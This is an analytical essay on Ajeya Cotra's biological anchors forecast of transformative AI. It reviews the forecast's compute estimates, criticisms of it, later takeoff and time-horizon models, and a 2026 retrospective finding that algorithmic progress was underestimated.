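*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report written at Open Philanthropy, uses six biological anchors to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with the algorithms of 2020. Cotra defines TAI as AI that could raise world economic growth from about 3 percent a year to about 30 percent. The estimate is the first step in her framework, which, as Epoch AI explains, treats compute as a key bottleneck to progress.

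Three of them imagine a neural network somewhat larger than the brain. Cotra assumes it would use about 10¹⁶ FLOP per *subjective second*, meaning the work it does in the time a person would need one second for. That is ten times her central estimate for the brain. Judging by existing networks, it would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Then

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per training example × number of examples.

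The number of examples rises almost in proportion to the number of parameters. The length of each example, which she calls the effective horizon length, was her biggest source of uncertainty. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback on each prediction within about a second, but a model learning to master a new job over several months might need examples that each last months.

She therefore divided the possibilities into three ranges. The short-horizon anchor has a median example length of 32 seconds, the medium-horizon anchor 8.8 hours and the long-horizon anchor about a year. An 8.8-hour example lasts about 3.2 × 10⁴ seconds, so it takes 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Her median for the whole medium-horizon training run is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which implies roughly 10¹⁴ examples.

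The lifetime anchor starts with the computation one person's brain performs from birth to adulthood. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs 10²⁴ FLOP in a billion seconds, or 32 years. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because AI models need much more experience than people do. GPT-3, for instance, was trained on about as much text as a person could read in 100 such lifetimes.

For the evolution anchor, she estimated the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. She assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that 10²¹ individuals were alive at any time, each performing 10⁴ FLOP/s. Over about 10¹⁶ seconds, that gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

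The genome anchor assumes a network that uses as much computation as the other large networks but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. Each training example would last years, like a generation in evolution. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a network. She calculated that, if the idea worked, a similar network a tenth the size of a mouse's brain could have been trained to learn new video games for about $2 million, but nobody had managed it.

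| Anchor | Median training compute with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁷, later raised to 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | not estimated | 10% |

The lifetime median rose because Cotra ruled out very small amounts of compute. DeepMind had spent around $1 million and used about 10²³ FLOP to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft. If so little compute were enough for transformative AI, she reasoned, some company would probably have built it already. She set the probability to zero below 10²³ FLOP and reduced it between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, with smaller reductions at higher amounts.

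The weights are her own judgments. She was fairly confident that the evolution anchor was high enough, because AI had already advanced with far less computation than evolution used. By her estimate, AlphaStar's entire training took less computation than all animal brains perform in one second, whereas the first animals with neurons were probably something like tiny jellyfish.

### From an amount of compute to a date

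The rest of the model estimates when a developer could afford each amount. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists the values Cotra used. The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and spending then doubles about every 2.5 years. The price of compute halves every 2.5 years. Better algorithms halve the compute needed every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. In a 2022 update, Cotra estimated that a dollar would buy 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2025.

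These figures are enough for a simplified date for the medium-horizon anchor, if the compute needed halves every 2 years:

- The largest run in 2025 uses 10⁹ × 3.8 × 10¹⁸ = 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP.
- Five years of better algorithms reduce the requirement from 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP to 5.3 × 10³³.
- The requirement is then 1.4 million times the largest run, a gap of 20.4 doublings.
- Spending and prices each close 0.4 doublings a year and algorithms close 0.5, for a total of 1.3.
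- Closing the gap takes 20.4 / 1.3, or 15.7 years, so the date is about 2041.

The full model spreads each anchor over a wide range of values, limits how far algorithms can improve, and slows the growth of spending as it approaches 1 percent of the largest economy's output. According to Hadshar, Cotra's best guesses gave about an 8 percent chance that enough compute would be available by 2030, 46 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes the same result as a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2052. In 2020 Cotra gave 2050 as her overall median, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

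In the simplified calculation, the forecast date also depends heavily on the brain estimate. Cotra notes that raising the model's FLOP per subjective second tenfold raises the training compute about a hundredfold, because a larger model also needs more examples. At 1.3 doublings a year, a hundredfold increase delays the date by about five years. Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, would therefore spread the date over about 20 years. The objection that neural signals need finer time steps can shift the date by years, but only by changing the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s.

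### Three criticisms

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, argued in 2021 that we can't infer from the brain's operation count how much compute a differently designed machine needs. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He expected researchers to discover new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant, and expected AI sooner than Cotra did.

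Holden Karnofsky, who helped to lead Open Philanthropy, replied to skeptics in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He values the method for setting limits on plausible dates, and he agrees with most of the specific weaknesses that critics have raised. This answers part of Yudkowsky's objection. If evolution produced human intelligence with 10⁴¹ FLOP, that is some reason to think researchers won't need much more. But an upper limit can't rule out a design that needs much less compute, so a forecast based on it could still be decades too late.

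The blogger nostalgebraist objected instead that the elaborate model mostly restates one assumption, that computers will keep getting exponentially cheaper. If they do, developers will eventually be able to afford the compute for any anchor, even a rerun of evolution. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that the compute distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. At 1.3 doublings a year, progress covers 20 orders of magnitude in about 51 years. So even with enormous uncertainty about how much compute is required, the forecast dates fall mostly within this century if the growth continues.

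Alexander answers that we can learn more from a forecast than from the assumption it depends on. That is fair, but nostalgebraist was right that a few inputs determine the result. Hadshar reports that in 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, to predict several of these inputs. With their median answers, the same model gives about 2090 instead of 2050. The largest single cause of the difference is their forecast that spending would double every 8.4 years.

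The superforecasters' inputs were no better. They expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million by 2024, but Epoch AI estimated that a run in 2023 had already cost more. They also did not accept the model itself. With their inputs, it gave a 35 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their own median forecast was under 4 percent.

Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organization Apollo Research objected that the forecast was overconfident. Cotra had given the training requirement a wide distribution but used single values for how quickly prices fall and algorithms improve. Errors in a growth rate compound. Over ten years, a 1.4-fold annual improvement grows to about 30-fold, and a threefold annual improvement to about 59,000-fold. A model that allowed for both rates would have put much more probability on early dates.

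In Cotra's defense, she published a spreadsheet in which readers could change these values, and she warned that she had spent the least time on algorithms. Both made it easy for critics to find the weak point. But her published probabilities, including the 8 percent chance by 2030, did not account for the warning.

### Feedback from automation

In Cotra's model, AI doesn't speed up its own development. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added that possibility in 2023. He summarizes the work in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, which assumes that AI capabilities increase continuously with training compute and work on algorithms. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can readily do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.

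Before that point, AI can do a growing share of the tasks. This speeds up research on chips and algorithms and attracts investment, so effective compute grows faster and AI can do still more. Davidson's central guess was that going from 20 percent of tasks to all of them takes about 10,000 times as much effective compute. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, this increase takes about seven years without that feedback and less with it. According to Alexander, the change moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

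Davidson's model is weakest in its assumed relation between effective compute and the share of tasks that AI can do. Nobody has measured this relation across the economy, so Davidson had to combine indirect evidence, such as how animals' behavior varies with brain size. His model also still uses an estimate of the total compute that AGI requires, so it retains much of Cotra's uncertainty.

### Counting orders of magnitude

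Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a simpler argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high school student, and counted the orders of magnitude of effective compute between them. He estimated that growth in training compute was adding about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms about another half. At that pace, there would be another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 by 2027, and he thought this could plausibly produce AGI.

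The argument works only if the two jumps are equal on some scale, and the school ages don't provide one. GPT-4 could answer more questions about law and medicine than any high school student, but it made mistakes that a young child would avoid. At best, the school ages rank the models, so equal steps in compute need not bring equal steps in ability.

His unit for compute is also imprecise. Half an order of magnitude a year from algorithms is about a threefold gain, but published estimates range from under twofold to about 60-fold. Over four years, a gain of 1.7-fold a year adds up to about one order of magnitude, while 60-fold a year adds up to about seven. He also expected gains from what he called "unhobbling", such as letting models use tools or reason at length, but these gains have no natural unit of compute.

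Still, he was right that such gains would matter. OpenAI released its first reasoning model three months after the essays appeared, and progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index sped up. This evidence supports his expectation of rapid improvement but not his claim about where it leads.

### The 2026 review

In February 2026, Alexander compared these forecasts with events in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He drew on a 2025 report card in which John Crox put newer measurements from Epoch AI into Davidson's model. Alexander found that Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and the price of compute but had greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. They had expected algorithms to improve by about 30 percent a year, but the measured rate was about 200 percent, or threefold. Overall, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew about 10.7-fold.

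The figure of 3.6 needs care because the same review also uses it for the measured growth of raw compute. Cotra's inputs for the years after 2025 imply growth of 2^1.3, or about 2.5-fold a year, and Crox gives 2.5 for Davidson's original model. The forecast was much too slow on either figure.

Cotra's error arose because she relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study, which found a rate of about 1.7-fold a year, and then assumed a slower rate. She reasoned that researchers can improve faster on one narrow test than on a broad ability. Alexander argues that she should have assumed a faster rate, because matching AlexNet was an easy target and algorithms appear to improve faster on hard ones.

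Repeating the simplified calculation with other rates for algorithms, applied from 2020, shows how much this one input matters:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Date for the medium-horizon anchor |
|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (halving every 2 years) | 2041 |
| 1.7-fold (the AlexNet rate) | 2037 |
| 3-fold (the measured rate in Alexander's review) | 2031 |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 2028 |

The "measured" rate is uncertain, and part of it may depend on training runs continuing to grow. The calculation also assumes too large a training run for 2025, at 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, while the outside estimate for GPT-4.5 is about a tenth of that. Starting from a tenth as much compute delays the 2041 date by about two and a half years and the 2031 date by less than a year and a half.

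Crox made two changes to Davidson's model that together move full automation of the economy from 2040 to about 2030. The new growth rates from Epoch AI alone move it to late 2034. The rest of the shift comes from assuming that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, which reduces the compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³², measured with 2022 algorithms. Crox calls this assumption the more debatable of the two changes. Alexander's review reports that the model gives AGI in about 2030 once Epoch AI's numbers replace the old ones, but only about half of the shift comes from those measurements, and the rest depends on a judgment about what current AI can do.

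### The reply to the review

Alexander concludes that Cotra's method was sound but that one bad input made the forecast wrong. He adds that the choice of anchors hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest ones roughly cancel out. Keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast.

A rebuttal on the LessWrong forum rejects this defense. It accepts that a chain of rough guesses can work when each guess is nearly right. If five multiplied guesses are each off by a factor of two in random directions, the errors partly cancel, and the answer is typically off by a factor of about five. But one guess with no connection to reality can ruin the result, and averaging it with others hides the problem. The rebuttal's example is the evolution anchor, which depends almost entirely on the number of nematodes. It argues that these worms' computation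 has nothing to do with how humans evolved, and that readers should also doubt the other figures from a method that produces this one.

This is a good argument against treating the anchors as independent measurements of one quantity. It is a weaker argument against using the evolution anchor as an upper bound, because an upper bound can be far above the actual value and still be correct. The evolution anchor also had a weight of only 10 percent.

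The two sides also disagree about reasoning models. Alexander thinks no change has been large enough to count as Yudkowsky's new paradigm, since scaling laws have mostly held. The rebuttal argues that letting models think for longer is just the sort of discovery Yudkowsky had in mind, since it gave large gains without another hundredfold increase in training compute. One commenter defended Cotra, arguing that this was a gain of perhaps two years, after which thinking time becomes too expensive to keep increasing.

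Their dispute depends partly on what counts as a paradigm. But a forecast based on training compute alone would have missed the speed-up after September 2024. A forecast based on effective compute can account for the speed-up only by attributing it to better algorithms afterwards.

### What anyone can score so far

The rebuttal declares Yudkowsky the winner because his dates were earlier, and Alexander treats 2030 as a success because it matches what many forecasters now expect. Both compare forecasts with other forecasts. People don't agree on what would count as human-level or transformative AI, and there is no agreed date on which it arrived. If it arrives in 2050, Cotra's median will have been right despite her error about algorithms.

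Researchers can estimate spending, prices and, less precisely, algorithmic progress year by year, so they can check these inputs to the forecasts. Cotra forecast spending well and algorithmic progress badly. Estimates of how much compute transformative AI needs remain almost untested.

Only the lowest anchor, the lifetime anchor, has been tested so far. Alexander's review puts GPT-3's training compute at about 10²³ FLOP. At 10.7-fold growth a year, the largest runs of 2026 would use the equivalent of about 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is well above the lifetime anchor's median, yet the world economy is growing far more slowly than 30 percent a year. But Cotra gave this anchor only a 5 percent weight, and the same calculation puts today's models at about one-seventieth of the short-horizon median. Any of the other five anchors could still be right, though all six could also be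 wrong.

Faster growth also makes the brain estimate less important. At 10.7-fold growth a year, developers make up for a hundredfold underestimate of the training requirement in about two years, compared with five in Cotra's model. If the brain does ten times as much computation as Carlsmith estimated, the forecast date would change little at that growth rate, but it would change more if growth slowed.

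### Forecasts without a brain anchor

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, bases its threshold on tasks instead of biology. In its 2026 forecasts, the group starts from METR's time horizons and estimates how long a horizon AI would need before it could take over the programming at an AI company. It then models how much faster research would go after that. According to Alexander's review, the group guessed that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months to begin seriously improving itself.

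A rough version of the first step is easy to reproduce. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Three weeks of work is about 120 hours, which is 3.3 doublings away, and three months is about 500 hours, which is 5.4 doublings away. If horizons double every four months, AI reaches three weeks in about March 2027 and three months near the end of that year. Across METR's confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for the starting point, the dates range from mid-2026 to spring 2028.

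The shape of the trend matters even more. AI Futures allows for growth in which each doubling takes less time than the last, since a model that can do a one-year task may already have most of the skills for a two-year one. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite within 40 months. Such a curve is hard to tell from an ordinary exponential on the evidence so far, because the two differ most at task lengths that METR can't yet measure reliably.

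Compute is still one of the things that make horizons grow in these forecasts, so a slowdown in spending would delay the dates. But the forecasts don't require an estimate of how many operations a brain performs, and researchers can measure progress toward the threshold on the same scale as the threshold. This is an improvement on Cotra's anchors, which only the arrival of transformative AI could confirm.

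The threshold is a guess, though. Alexander cautions that a horizon of weeks in real work could correspond to a very different number on METR's chart, perhaps a much higher one.

Forecasters also use personal judgment to decide which inputs are plausible. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads AI Futures, recalls that he once replaced the values he disagreed with in Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. A critic asked what the model was for if the same spreadsheet could produce 2030 or 2050 depending on who filled it in. Kokotajlo answered that working through the model had changed his intuitions, not the other way around, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe.
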